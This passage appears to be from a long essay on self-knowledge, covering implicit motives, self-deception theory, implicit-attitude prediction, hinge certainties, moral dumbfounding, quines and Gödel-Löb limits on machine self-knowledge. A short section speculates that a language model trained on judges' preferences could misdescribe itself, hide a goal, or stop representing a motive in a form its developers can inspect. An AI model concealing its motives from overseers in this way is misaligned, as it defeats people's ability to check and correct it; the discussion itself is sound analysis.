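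The correlation may also be an overestimate. Older studies found closer agreement than newer ones, and Köllner and Schultheiss suspect that early researchers, who hoped to replace the laborious stories with questionnaires, mostly published the studies in which the two measures agreed. Agreement was also no closer in samples of older people than in samples of younger people, although average ages ranged from about 17 to 75. It should have been closer if people learned their implicit motives with age, but these studies compared different groups of people instead of following the same people over time.

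Even a correlation of zero between implicit and explicit measures would not prove that people cannot detect their implicit motives. Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues (2005), in a meta-analysis of studies that measured attitudes in both ways, list five possible reasons for a low correlation, and a lack of introspective access is only one. People may also distort their answers or fail to retrieve the relevant memories. The tests may work too differently to compare, or they may measure two unrelated things. If Daniel's love of command and his belief in service are unrelated, his questionnaire accurately measured his belief in service but did not measure his love of command.

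### Deceiving yourself to deceive others

In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, Robert Trivers proposed an evolutionary reason for hiding a motive from oneself. Animals can gain by deceiving one another, so natural selection should favor those that spot deception. This should also favor deceivers who don't know the truth, because they cannot give it away. *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (Pinker, 2011) quotes Trivers's conclusion that selection works by "rendering some facts and motives unconscious so as not to betray" the deception.

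Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, developed the idea into a full theory. A liar has to keep track of both the truth and the lie, and the effort or nervousness may show. If Daniel believes that he only wants to help, he has no lie to keep track of or be nervous about. People may also punish him less if they discover his real motive, because he meant what he said. Von Hippel and Trivers add that people who think too well of themselves show more confidence than they should, which helps them socially.

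The theory has to explain how one person can be both the deceiver and the deceived. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that the mind is divided in several ways. A person can have conscious and unconscious memories of the same event, or conscious and unconscious attitudes to the same thing. Automatic processes can also act on information that deliberate ones lack.

Pinker admires the theory, but he objected in a commentary published with the paper that psychologists apply it too widely. He pointed to an experiment by Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch (2008), in which people tended to mistake a flattering, digitally altered photograph of themselves for the real one. They may just have been wrong about how they looked. Pinker argued that self-deception requires a mind to have two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one distorted, and that the part with the accurate one must control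 what the other part learns. He asked whether there was any evidence that these people's brains held an accurate version of the face.

Pinker also argued that self-deception makes no evolutionary sense without an audience. Psychologists often suggest that people overestimate their chances because this gives them the courage to try. Suppose a venture with a 35% chance of success is worth attempting, but a person attempts only things that seem to have a better than 50% chance. Evolution could make her believe the chance is 70%, or it could leave her belief accurate and lower her threshold to 30%. Her behavior would be the same, but with the lower threshold she would still have the right figure for other decisions. Pinker compares the first solution to rigging a thermometer to read too high because you keep dressing too warmly. You would then also leave your potted plants outside on a freezing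 night.

An audience changes this, because other people respond to what a person appears to believe. Daniel's voice and face may reveal an accurate belief even if he acts exactly as he would if he held a false one.

In an older experiment, described in *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon* (1979), Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim looked for the two representations by playing people recordings of voices and asking which were their own. When people failed to recognize their own voice, their skin often still responded as if they had. But William Douglas and Kerry Gibbins later found the same mismatch with the voices of acquaintances, which people have no obvious motive to disown. The body may simply register that a voice is familiar before the person can identify it.

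Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the effect of an audience more directly in *Deception and self-deception* (2019), with 688 people in two experiments. After a difficult mental task, they told some participants that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. These participants became more overconfident about their performance, even in private. Partly random feedback also raised some people's confidence, and these people were more persuasive. The results are good evidence for the social part of Trivers's argument. But the experiments concerned how well people had done on a task, and did not show that they still knew the truth at some level. A person who remembers the easy questions and forgets the hard ones can become overconfident without ever having a second, accurate estimate.

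David Dunning, in another commentary published with the 2011 paper, suggested that people may deceive others well because they don't care what is true. Daniel might never have asked himself why he wants the job, and so would have no accurate answer to hide. Another difficulty for the theory is that people seem to be bad at spotting lies, which would make hiding the truth from oneself less useful. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined many experiments and found that people judged correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that most of these experiments involve strangers with little at stake and no chance to ask questions. Both points are reasonable, and the laboratory result is weak evidence about how well Daniel's wife can read him.

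### Predicting your own hidden attitudes

Studies that compare stories with questionnaires don't ask people to predict what their stories will reveal. Adam Hahn, Charles Judd and colleagues took the more direct approach of asking for such predictions in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2014), but they studied attitudes instead of motives.

In the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, a person sorts faces and words into categories as fast as possible using two keys. In one round, White faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces share the other with unpleasant words. In another round, the pairing is reversed. Someone who is faster with the first pairing gets a score indicating a more positive reaction to White people. Many psychologists assumed that these reactions are unconscious, partly because the scores correlate only weakly with what people say about their attitudes. Hofmann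 and colleagues put the average correlation at 0.24.

Hahn and colleagues asked people to look at pictures for five such tests and predict their scores before taking them. Three tests compared White people with Asian, Black or Latino people, and the others compared celebrities with ordinary people and children with adults. For each person, the researchers correlated the five predictions with the five scores. Goedderz and Hahn (2024) report in *Awareness and Calibration* that the median correlation was 0.65, so a typical participant had a fairly good idea of which tests would show the strongest bias.

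The participants were much worse at predicting how their biases compared with other people's. Most described all their biases as mild, and as milder than other people's. If everyone chooses the label "slightly", no one can tell from the labels who is most biased, even if each person ranks their own reactions correctly. Goedderz and Hahn call the ability to sense one's own reactions *awareness*, and the ability to describe their strength on a common scale *calibration*.

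*Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications, all run by Hahn or under his close supervision. The average within-person correlation between predicted and actual test results was 0.56 after a statistical correction. It was 0.61 in the laboratory but 0.37 online, and 0.60 for students but 0.36 for the general public. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) found that people could also predict their results on tests of gender stereotyping.

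These people might have been relying on general knowledge, as Nisbett and Wilson would have suspected. Anyone who has heard of racial prejudice could guess that the race tests would show some. But people's predictions matched their own scores better than other participants' predictions did, which general knowledge alone would not explain. Goedderz and Hahn also ran the experiment with baked goods, about which there is less cultural agreement. They asked 105 people in Cologne to predict their reactions to croissants, cake, crispbread and other items compared with plain bread. The participants predicted the pattern of their scores about as well as 359 others had predicted theirs for social groups, and they were better calibrated. For scores of the same size, people tended to say "moderate" or "strong" about food but "mild" about social groups.

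This comparison is a problem for the theory of repression. Most people are more ashamed of racial bias than of preferring cake to bread, so if the mind kept shameful reactions out of consciousness, people should have predicted them less accurately. They predicted both about equally well, but described the shameful ones more gently. Racial bias on a reaction-time test is very different from the wishes that interested Freud, though. The result is also a problem for von Hippel and Trivers, who used the difference between conscious and unconscious attitudes to explain how people can deceive themselves.

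Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2026), in *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*, suggest instead that people may predict their implicit attitudes by consulting their ordinary opinions, which often match them. The baked goods results don't rule this out, because someone who knows that she likes croissants can guess how she will react to them. To test between the two explanations, Kurdi and colleagues introduced 6,794 people to unfamiliar things, and shifted their implicit reactions in one direction and their stated opinions in the other. People then predicted their implicit reactions poorly or not at all, and often got the direction of the change wrong.

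*Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, an earlier version of the paper, reports a standardized relationship between prediction and score of 0.35 among people whose reactions and opinions agreed, and 0.06 among people whose reactions and opinions conflicted. In *The Explicit Anchor*, Nudler, Morris and Kurdi report three further experiments with 3,182 people and made-up words. When reactions and opinions conflicted, predictions were less accurate than chance, as they would be if people were basing them on their opinions.

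A little evidence suggests instead that people can sense their implicit reactions directly. *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, a conference poster by Andreychik and Bayha (2025), describes an experiment in which 204 people were shown a new image either 30 times, too briefly to notice it, or not at all. Only those who had been shown the image predicted their implicit reactions accurately. But repeated exposure often makes people like something more, so they may have noticed that they liked the image and inferred their implicit reactions from that.

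The new attitudes in these experiments were also only minutes old. In the experiments by Kurdi and colleagues, stated opinions shifted more than twice as much as implicit reactions, so people may have felt a faint reaction but given more weight to a clear opinion. Reactions to familiar groups may be easier to feel. Still, the simplest reading is that people predict their implicit attitudes mostly by inference, and predict wrongly when their opinions mislead them.

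Hahn's results nevertheless show that a weak correlation between a questionnaire and an indirect test is poor evidence that people cannot know their scores. Many people could predict theirs once someone explained the test and asked. Hahn and Gawronski found in *Facing one's implicit biases* that making the predictions also made people more willing to admit to being biased. Researchers could test Daniel the same way, by explaining how they score the stories and asking him to predict his score for power. If he could, his motive was accessible to him even though he had not reported it.

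### Which mechanisms a machine could share

A system that feels no distress has nothing to repress in Freud's sense, although training might teach it to avoid certain topics.

Implicit motives depend on emotional systems that evolution produced, so we have no reason to expect a machine to have a human need for power. But a similar gap between motives and self-description could develop in any system that learns to act from one kind of feedback and to describe itself from another. If nothing corrects the mismatches, the description can stay wrong indefinitely, even if nothing is actively hiding the motives.

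Trivers presented his argument as one about natural selection, but it needs only a system whose rewards depend on what listeners believe about it, listeners who can sometimes detect deliberate deception, and a process that strengthens whatever earns more reward. Developers often train language models to give answers that human or automated judges prefer, which can include answers about the model itself. A model could therefore learn to describe itself however the judges prefer, whether or not the description is true.

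Pinker's argument about evolution also applies to training, because a reward for answers acts on what a system does and not directly on what it represents. A model can earn the reward without deceiving itself, by changing only its words while still representing the truth internally. This may happen when researchers train a model not to disclose a goal. Humans face an additional pressure to deceive themselves because their faces and voices can reveal what they know. Developers can inspect a chatbot's activations for similar signs. If they also penalized the model for internal signs of concealment, they could create the pressure that Trivers described, because the model could avoid the penalty by no longer representing its motive in a form that they, or the model itself, could read.

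Rewards could also improve self-reports. Goedderz and Hahn think people describe their tastes in food more accurately than their biases, partly because they have more practice talking about food and partly because they have less to lose by using strong words about it. A system rewarded for accurate self-descriptions, including unflattering ones, would have no such reason to soften them. But its trainers would need an independent way to know which descriptions were accurate.

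## Assumptions so basic that they may not be statements

Daniel's love of being in charge is a state that he has and other people may lack, so a psychologist could in principle find it. Some assumptions behind a person's reasoning may not be states of that kind. Suppose Mia knows that the library closes on Mondays and that today is Monday, and concludes that the library is closed. She can report both facts. She also relied on something to get from the facts to the conclusion, but this may not have been a third fact in her memory. Some philosophers argue that it could not have been. If they are right, a report of the deepest assumptions fails at the first step, because the mind contains no sentence or belief to read.

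### Achilles and the Tortoise

The argument goes back to a comic dialogue of 1895. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagined the two rivals discussing a piece of Euclid after their race. The Tortoise asks Achilles to write three statements in his notebook:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

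(Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise then describes two readers. The first agrees that Z follows from A and B, but doubts A and B. The second accepts A and B, but does not accept that Z follows from them. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as the second reader and to force it by logic to accept Z.

Achilles does the natural thing and asks the Tortoise to accept the missing step as well:

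(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts C as soon as it is in the notebook. Achilles says that it must now accept Z, because Z follows from A, B and C. But the Tortoise has accepted only those three statements, and has not accepted that Z follows from them. So Achilles has to write that down too:

(D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D but still does not accept Z. Achilles protests that Logic would tell it that it had no choice. The Tortoise replies that whatever Logic tells it is worth writing down, so Achilles adds E. Months later he is still writing. The Tortoise thinks they have reached 1,001 steps and that several million remain.

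Calling Achilles's additions C₁, C₂ and so on, the pattern is

C₁: (A and B) → Z

C₂: (A and B and C₁) → Z

Cₙ₊₁: (A and B and C₁ and … and Cₙ) → Z

The lines are all true, but none of them helps, because each only gives the Tortoise one more statement to accept. The Tortoise lacks the habit of drawing conclusions from what it accepts. Ordinary readers infer Z from A and B without needing C, and C doesn't help a reader who never draws conclusions.

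Logicians avoid the regress by separating premises from *rules of inference*. A premise is a statement an argument starts from, and a rule of inference permits a step from some statements to another. The rule the Tortoise needs once it has accepted C is *modus ponens*: from P and "if P, then Q", infer Q. Carroll drew no moral from the dialogue, and nobody replied to it in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi (2017). The philosopher Peter Winch later concluded that learning to infer means learning to do something, and that no set of explicit instructions can sum up a human activity.

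The dialogue is a problem for anyone who hopes to describe a mind by listing its beliefs. Achilles and the Tortoise could agree on every statement in the notebook, yet only Achilles could reason from them. The rule can still be put into words, as Achilles did at his first attempt with C, but accepting C did not enable the Tortoise to draw the conclusion.

Yudkowsky extended the point to minds in general in a 2008 essay, *Created Already in Motion*. If someone carved A, B and C into a rock, the rock would never arrive at Z, because nothing in it turns old statements into new ones. A mind needs what he calls a *dynamic*, something the system does rather than stores. The same is true of motives, since a mind that believes it is right to pull a toddler off a train track will not act on that belief unless some process already turns beliefs about what is right into action.

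This argument applies to every possible mind, human or machine, as the strongest form of the claim requires. But it shows only that a mind cannot consist entirely of statements, and a mind may still have an accurate statement of what it does.

An ordinary computer program can report its own rules of inference. Most computers keep a program's instructions in the same memory as its data, so a programmer can write modus ponens in a few lines of code and let the program read those lines. If a user asks how it reasons, it can print them. This would be a grounded report, since changing the rule would change the answer. Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what such a program could prove about its rules, but they don't prevent it from printing them. A language model differs because its way of reasoning came from training, which adjusted its weights, rather than from lines of code that somebody wrote.

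### Hinges, presuppositions and skills

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote the notes in *On Certainty* between late 1949 and April 1951. He was responding to G. E. Moore, who had claimed to know that he had two hands and that the earth had existed long before his birth. Wittgenstein agreed that nobody could sensibly doubt these things, but he denied that Moore knew them, because people who know something can say how they made sure of it. After an accident, a patient can look under the bandages to make sure he still has two hands. Most people have never checked, and they have no evidence that is more certain than the belief itself. Wittgenstein compared such certainties to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put."

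In *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty* (2024), written with Duncan Pritchard, Danièle Moyal-Sharrock argues that a hinge is a way of acting, not a statement, and cannot be true or false. It looks like a statement only when a philosopher puts it into words. If you point to your aching hand and tell a doctor, "This is a hand," she will be baffled. Your certainty that it is a hand shows in how you hold it out for her to examine.

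For this reason Moyal-Sharrock calls hinges ineffable, although she accepts that philosophers can state them, much as someone might state the rule of a game. Her claim is weaker than the word "ineffable" suggests, because everyone understands the sentence "This is a hand", even though nobody would learn anything from hearing it in the doctor's office.

Other philosophers think hinges are statements. Annalisa Coliva treats them as judgments that also serve as rules, and Pritchard disagrees with his coauthor about whether they are propositions. In *Animal in Epistemology*, Moyal-Sharrock argues that they cannot be propositions, because the search for justification would then never end. But the search could also stop at a statement that people accept without justification.

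Wittgenstein's own examples suggest that a hinge can be false. He wrote that everyone believed it was impossible to get to the moon, and that people who thought otherwise did not know much that everyone else knew. Astronauts first walked on the moon in 1969, the year his notes were published. He had allowed for such changes in another passage, which Crispin Wright (2004), in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, considers one of the clearer ones. It compares some statements to a riverbed that channels the rest, and adds that the bed can shift over time. Moyal-Sharrock can reply that the same sentence may be a hinge in one setting and an ordinary claim in another, but people in 1950 still took something false for granted about the moon.

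R. G. Collingwood, a British philosopher, looked for the basic assumptions behind questions. Anyone who asks "What is that thing for?" presupposes that it is for something. Research can overturn many presuppositions, such as a doctor's expectation that aspirin will make a patient sweat. But the doctor also presupposes that a cause is something people can produce or prevent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006), Collingwood called such a presupposition *absolute* because a doctor could not question it without undermining medicine.

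He thought that absolute presuppositions are neither true nor false, because they give rise to questions and do not answer any. In one of his examples, a car stops on a steep hill. A physicist blames the hill, since a car needs more power to climb, and a mechanic blames a loose cable. They do not contradict each other, because they mean different things by "cause". The driver prefers the mechanic's answer because he can fix the cable but cannot change the hill.

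This is persuasive for concepts, which people can choose to suit their purposes. It is less persuasive for another of Collingwood's absolute presuppositions, that nature is uniform. If the laws of physics changed tomorrow, it would be odd to deny that scientists had presupposed something false.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, was more interested in skills. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he observed that he could say he knew how to ride a bicycle, but that this did not mean he could tell anyone how he kept his balance. He had described the physics in an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. In modern notation, the curve that balances a lean of angle θ at speed v has the radius

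r = v² / (g × tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 meters per second and a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14 meters. Cyclists ride in roughly this way without having heard of the formula, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride.

Polanyi thought the explanation lay in attention. He argued that nobody can rely on a clue and attend fully to it at the same time. For example, a cyclist relies on the feel of the handlebars while attending to the road. This limits what a person can notice at one moment, and the limit may not be permanent. He wrote that people are "uncertain, or entirely ignorant" of such clues, which allows for some knowledge of them.

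John Searle called the capacities that allow thoughts and sentences to have a definite meaning *the Background*. If you ask a guest to cut the cake and he runs over it with a lawnmower, he has not done what you asked, even though you never said not to use one. People also take it for granted that a table will resist their touch. They would be astonished if a hand went through it, but Searle denied that they ordinarily hold a belief that tables are solid.

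In Searle's view the Background represents nothing, so it cannot be true or false. He still spoke of background "assumptions", a usage he called "oxymoronic". Schmitz (2013), in *Social Rules and the Social Background*, suggests instead that the Background does have content, but not in the form of concepts. He argues that we should call a capacity mental if it shows itself in conscious experience and intentional action, just as we call a skill musical because it shows itself in music.

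The four philosophers disagree about whether people believe what they most deeply rely on. Polanyi counted it as knowledge, while Searle thought of it as a set of capacities. Collingwood thought that a presupposition affects reasoning whether or not anyone believes it to be true, and Wittgenstein's readers still disagree about what he thought. But all four could give examples in ordinary words. None of them identified an assumption that nobody can put into words, though that would be hard to do. Their better-supported claim is that stating an assumption is different from relying on it.

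### Stating, noticing and justifying

Someone who says that a mind cannot know its own foundations may mean that it cannot state them, that it cannot notice them from within, or that it cannot justify them without arguing in a circle. An assumption can have one of these problems without the others.

Rules of inference are easy to state. Introductory logic textbooks state modus ponens, and their authors relied on it while writing. Lewis Carroll's Tortoise could read such a textbook and still infer nothing, even though the textbook describes the rule correctly. Skills are harder to state. A short formula captures only a little of what a cyclist does, though a longer description could capture more. A complete list of a neural network's weights, together with a description of its layers, specifies exactly how it processes any input, though a human reader would learn almost nothing from the list.

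An assumption that is easy to state can still go unnoticed for a long time. The statements that Achilles wrote down come from Euclid's First Proposition, which shows how to build a triangle with three equal sides on a given line. Euclid draws a circle around each end of the line, using the line as the radius, and takes a point where the circles cross as the third corner. His postulates don't guarantee that the circles share a point. If the ends of the line are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), the circles cross at (½, √3/2), and √3/2 is irrational. In a plane containing only points with rational coordinates, the circles would pass through each other without meeting. Readers could see the circles cross in the diagram, and mathematicians did not supply the missing axioms until the nineteenth century.

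Collingwood thought that historians could uncover assumptions by starting from what people asserted, working out which question they were answering, and then finding what they had to presuppose for the question to arise. David Corfield's notes on Collingwood's *An Essay on Metaphysics* list three case studies. In the one on causes, Collingwood argued that Newton's physics presupposed that some events have causes, Kant's that all events do, and the physics of Collingwood's own day that none do.

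This method uses evidence that anyone can read. A physicist who applies it to her own papers may discover what she has been taking for granted, but she has no privileged access to it, and a historian might notice it first. An assumption hidden from introspection can therefore still be discovered.

Whoever examines one assumption has to rely on others while doing so, so every examination probably leaves something unexamined. But it need not be the same assumption each time, just as a shop that never closes always has someone at the counter, yet every employee can take a day off. The exceptions would be assumptions that people need for every examination, such as basic logic or some trust in their own memory. Philosophers have evidently noticed these, because they have argued about them for centuries. But nobody can examine them without using them, so attempts to justify them become circular.

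*Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, another 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, begins with the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. The sun has risen every day so far, but that supports the belief only if the future will resemble the past, and the obvious evidence for this is that it always has.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with an urn. Someone draws nine balls, three red and six white, and wonders how likely the next one is to be red. Suppose she assumes that every ball has the same fixed chance of being red, and that before the first draw all values of this chance were equally likely. Then she should use Laplace's rule:

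(red balls drawn + 1) / (balls drawn + 2) = (3 + 1) / (9 + 2) = 4/11

If she assumes instead that the urn started with ten red and ten white balls, seven of the remaining eleven are red, and the answer is 7/11. Both assumptions gave red an even chance at the start, but the same nine draws lower that chance under one assumption and raise it under the other. She can state either assumption precisely and know that she is making it. She can use the draws to decide which to prefer only if she has some view about how plausible each was before the draws.

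Yudkowsky also imagines minds that expect something to stop happening if it has happened often. Their predictions keep failing, and if anyone asks why they persist, they answer that their method has never worked before, which by their own standards is a good reason to expect it to work next time.

He admits that his own defense is circular. He trusts experience because trusting it has worked. He adds that natural selection would have eliminated brains that did the opposite, but this is also a conclusion from experience. Still, he insists that examining an assumption with the only mind you have is different from refusing to examine it. People who lose their religious faith notice unanswered prayers while they still believe, and their doubts grow from there.

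Collingwood would have called it nonsense to ask for evidence that nature is uniform. Yudkowsky's willingness to ask such questions seems better, because asking them sometimes leads people to change their minds. But a mind that expects the opposite of what it has seen would approve its own assumptions every time it examined them, so passing such an examination does not prove that an assumption is right.

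### When people run out of moral reasons

If justification ends somewhere, an interviewer should be able to question people until they run out of reasons. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy tried this with 30 students in *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000). In one of their stories, a brother and sister named Mark and Julie sleep together once while traveling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

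Most of the students said this was wrong, and the interviewer argued against whatever reasons they gave. If a student mentioned birth defects, for example, the interviewer could point to the contraception. Students dropped one argument after another, but few changed their verdict, and some ended by saying they could not explain why but just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*. Students showed it much less when they discussed whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife.

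Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman replied in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that the people who condemned the siblings did have reasons. Readers do not have to believe the story's claim that nobody came to harm, and when Royzman and colleagues asked, many people doubted that the affair would be harmless. Others thought that some acts are wrong even if they hurt nobody. After setting aside everyone who endorsed one of these reasons, the researchers found almost nobody who condemned the siblings without a reason. Haidt's students may have stopped mentioning harm because the interviewer kept telling them that there was none, much as some people in the choice blindness experiments went along with a photograph they knew was wrong.

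But as Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests, people can endorse a reason on a questionnaire because it sounds plausible, even if it had nothing to do with their judgment. Cillian McHugh and colleagues made this objection in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020). They had people explain their judgments in their own words and checked whether they applied the harm reason consistently in other situations. Few people stated the reason, endorsed it and applied it consistently, and by these stricter standards the researchers again found dumbfounding.

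Even clear cases of dumbfounding would be ambiguous. A student who has forgotten her reasons for condemning sex between siblings, or never had access to them, will say that it is just wrong. So will a student whose most basic rule about families is that siblings should not sleep together. The second student has nothing to add when the interviewer asks why, just as most people have nothing to add when asked why pain is bad.

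Researchers could try to tell these students apart by changing the story and checking that they believe the new version. If a student's disapproval fades as she becomes convinced that the affair is harmless, her judgment depended on harm, whether or not she said so. If her disapproval stays the same however safe the affair becomes, "it's just wrong" may be the most accurate answer she could give.

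## What logic lets a machine know about itself

People who run out of reasons have no list of their own rules to consult, but a computer program can contain a complete description of itself. The logician Stephen Kleene generalized the method for doing this in his *recursion theorem* of 1938. The method avoids an infinite regress that, according to an old argument, would prevent any mind from describing itself fully. The argument is that a complete description of a mind would have to cover everything in the mind, including the description, so it would need a description of the description, and so on forever.

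### A program that prints itself

The method also works in English. Suppose someone follows this instruction exactly:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

The result is the whole instruction again. The quoted half contains no copy of itself. It doesn't need one, because the person uses it twice, once as ordinary words and once as a quotation. The same idea gives a two-line program in the language Python:

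```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap (`%r`) where the template itself belongs. The second line fills the gap with the template, in quotation marks, and prints the result. (In the template, `\n` starts a new line and `%%` stands for a single percent sign.) Programmers call a program that prints its own text a *quine*.

Kleene's theorem covers much more than printing. Let Q be any computation that takes the text of a program and some other input y. Then there is a program p that carries out Q on its own text:

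p(y) = Q(p, y)

The proof needs a routine s(f, x) that takes a two-input program f and returns f with its first input fixed at x. Let n be the program that computes Q(s(x, x), y) from x and y, and let p be s(n, n). Running p on y means running n on the inputs n and y, which gives Q(s(n, n), y). Since s(n, n) is p, this is Q(p, y).

Q could count the program's lines, search them for errors, or pick out the axioms the program reasons from. A machine can therefore store and print its whole program, including even its most basic axioms.

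However, a quine's printout is not a grounded report. If someone adds an instruction to ring a bell at the end of the Python program and leaves the template unchanged, the program rings the bell but prints the old text, which lacks that instruction. The original printout was accurate only because the programmer had made the template match the rest of the program. A program that reads its instructions from the computer's memory would print the new instruction too.

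A complete printout of a program's code may also fail to reveal a motive. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that, according to a rival programmer, thought it should get its queen out early. None of its code stated that rule. The habit came from many other rules working together.

People are in a worse position than the chess program. Their cells both follow DNA as instructions and copy it as text, much as a quine uses its template, but nobody can read their own DNA by introspection. Even a person with a perfect map of her brain would have to work out what her brain made her want.

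### Listing axioms and proving them sound

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 limit what a reasoning system can prove about itself. They apply to any system S that includes basic arithmetic, has proofs a computer can check, and is *consistent*, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that arithmetic could express facts about proofs. He then built a sentence H that is true exactly when the formal system S has no proof of H. If S could prove H, it could also prove that it had a proof of H, which amounts to the negation of H. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove H, and H is therefore true.

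The second theorem follows from carrying out this reasoning within S. S can prove "If S is consistent, then H." If S could also prove its own consistency, it could prove H, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

Martin Löb proved a stronger result in 1955. S might not need to prove its own consistency if it could at least prove, of one particular statement P, that a proof of P in S would make P true. Writing □P for "S can prove P," Löb's theorem is:

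If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

S can prove □P → P, meaning "If S can prove P, then P," only if it can already prove P. Löb's argument uses a sentence L that means "If S can prove L, then P." Assume that S proves □P → P. Now suppose, within S, that L is provable. Then it is also provable that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. By the assumption, P is then true. S has therefore proved that if L is provable, P is true. This is what L says, so S has proved L. S can also prove that L is provable, and P follows.

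Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is "0 = 1." Because 0 is not 1, "If S proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "S does not prove that 0 = 1," which means that S is consistent. So S can prove its own consistency only if it can also prove that 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

A machine can therefore state its axioms but cannot justify them by proving that they never lead to a contradiction. A stronger system could prove that S is consistent, but it could not prove its own consistency. Even if S could prove its own consistency, the proof would give little assurance, since an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

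These theorems probably do not apply directly to people. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel used them to argue that either no computer program can accurately simulate the human mind or there is some truth of arithmetic that the mind cannot settle. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, objects that this treats people as infallible and as reasoning only by formal rules, and psychologists have good evidence against both. A single contradiction lets a formal system prove that 0 = 1, whereas a person with contradictory beliefs about a train timetable might miss a train but would not conclude that 0 = 1. Charlesworth compares the mistake to inferring that chess players never break the rules from the fact that the rules never put two pieces on one square.

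Charlesworth is right about people as they are, although the theorems still limit any formal system that people adopt as their standard of proof. The theorems don't limit reports of motives. People with inconsistent beliefs can still tell when they are hungry, and Dennett's chess program could correctly display that it favors early queen moves whether or not it could prove anything about its own consistency.

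### Knowing which machine you are

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines. He argued that every consistent machine that can do arithmetic has a sentence like H that it cannot prove, but that a human can see is true. Paul Benacerraf replied in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967) that a human can see that the sentence is true only by first knowing that the machine is consistent. He then carefully rebuilt the argument and drew a different conclusion.

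Suppose a mathematician called Ruth can prove only true things, and knows this. She therefore knows that the things she can prove are consistent. Now suppose that Ruth is a machine and establishes that she is program number 4,017. She can then prove that program 4,017 is consistent. Since she is that program, it can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it must then be inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption that Ruth can prove only true things.

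Lucas blamed the contradiction on the assumption that Ruth is a machine. Benacerraf pointed out that it can equally come from the assumption that she can find out which machine she is. In his version, three things cannot all hold of any program. Ruth can prove that the program includes basic arithmetic, she can prove that she can prove everything it can, and it can in fact prove everything she can. Ruth could still be a machine if she were unable to prove one of the first two. He concluded that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one." (A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory.)

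The limit depends on how Ruth identifies the program. She can refer to it as "whatever program is running in my head" and prove that it is consistent without contradiction, because that description doesn't tell her what the program is. The contradiction appears only when she has the program's text. Similarly, if she could read the program of an exact copy of herself, she could not prove both that it included arithmetic and that she could prove everything it could.

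All this concerns proof, and Shapiro (2006) notes in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* that Ruth could still have very good evidence that she is program 4,017. She could, for instance, compare the program's answers with her own on a million questions. Shapiro adds that Gödel had made essentially the same point about evidence in his 1951 lecture. Nobody has mathematical certainty about which brain they have either, and neurologists don't need it for their work.

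William Reinhardt made the problem precise by adding a symbol K, for "I know that," to ordinary arithmetic. His axioms for K include:

- Kφ → φ (whatever I know is true)
- K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) (I know what follows from what I know)
- Kφ → KKφ (if I know something, I know that I know it)

The machine also knows these axioms. In particular it knows K(Kφ → φ), that whatever it knows is true. Let Wₑ be the set of numbers that program e lists. Reinhardt compared two claims:

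"I am a machine and I know which one": ∃e K∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ)

"I know that I am some machine": K∃e ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ)

The two claims differ only in the order of "there is a program e" and "I know that". A detective can know that someone in the house is the thief without knowing who. Reinhardt proved that knowing which machine you are contradicts the axioms. He conjectured that knowing you are some machine does not, and Timothy Carlson proved this in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000).

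Samuel Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, found what a machine must give up to know its exact program. For each number n, he writes a set of axioms that includes arithmetic, most of the rules for K, and the claim "What I know is exactly what program n lists." A computer can list everything that follows from these axioms, but for most values of n that list differs from program n's, so the claim is false. Kleene's theorem guarantees that the two lists match for some n. The claim is then true, and a machine with those axioms knows its own program.

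Everything the machine knows is true, but Alexander left this principle out of what the machine knows. A machine of this kind can know that it is always right and that it has some program, or it can know exactly which program it has, but it cannot know both. Alexander also reports that there are families of machines, arranged in a ranking, in which each machine knows the exact program of every machine in the family, including its own, and knows that those ranked below it are truthful.

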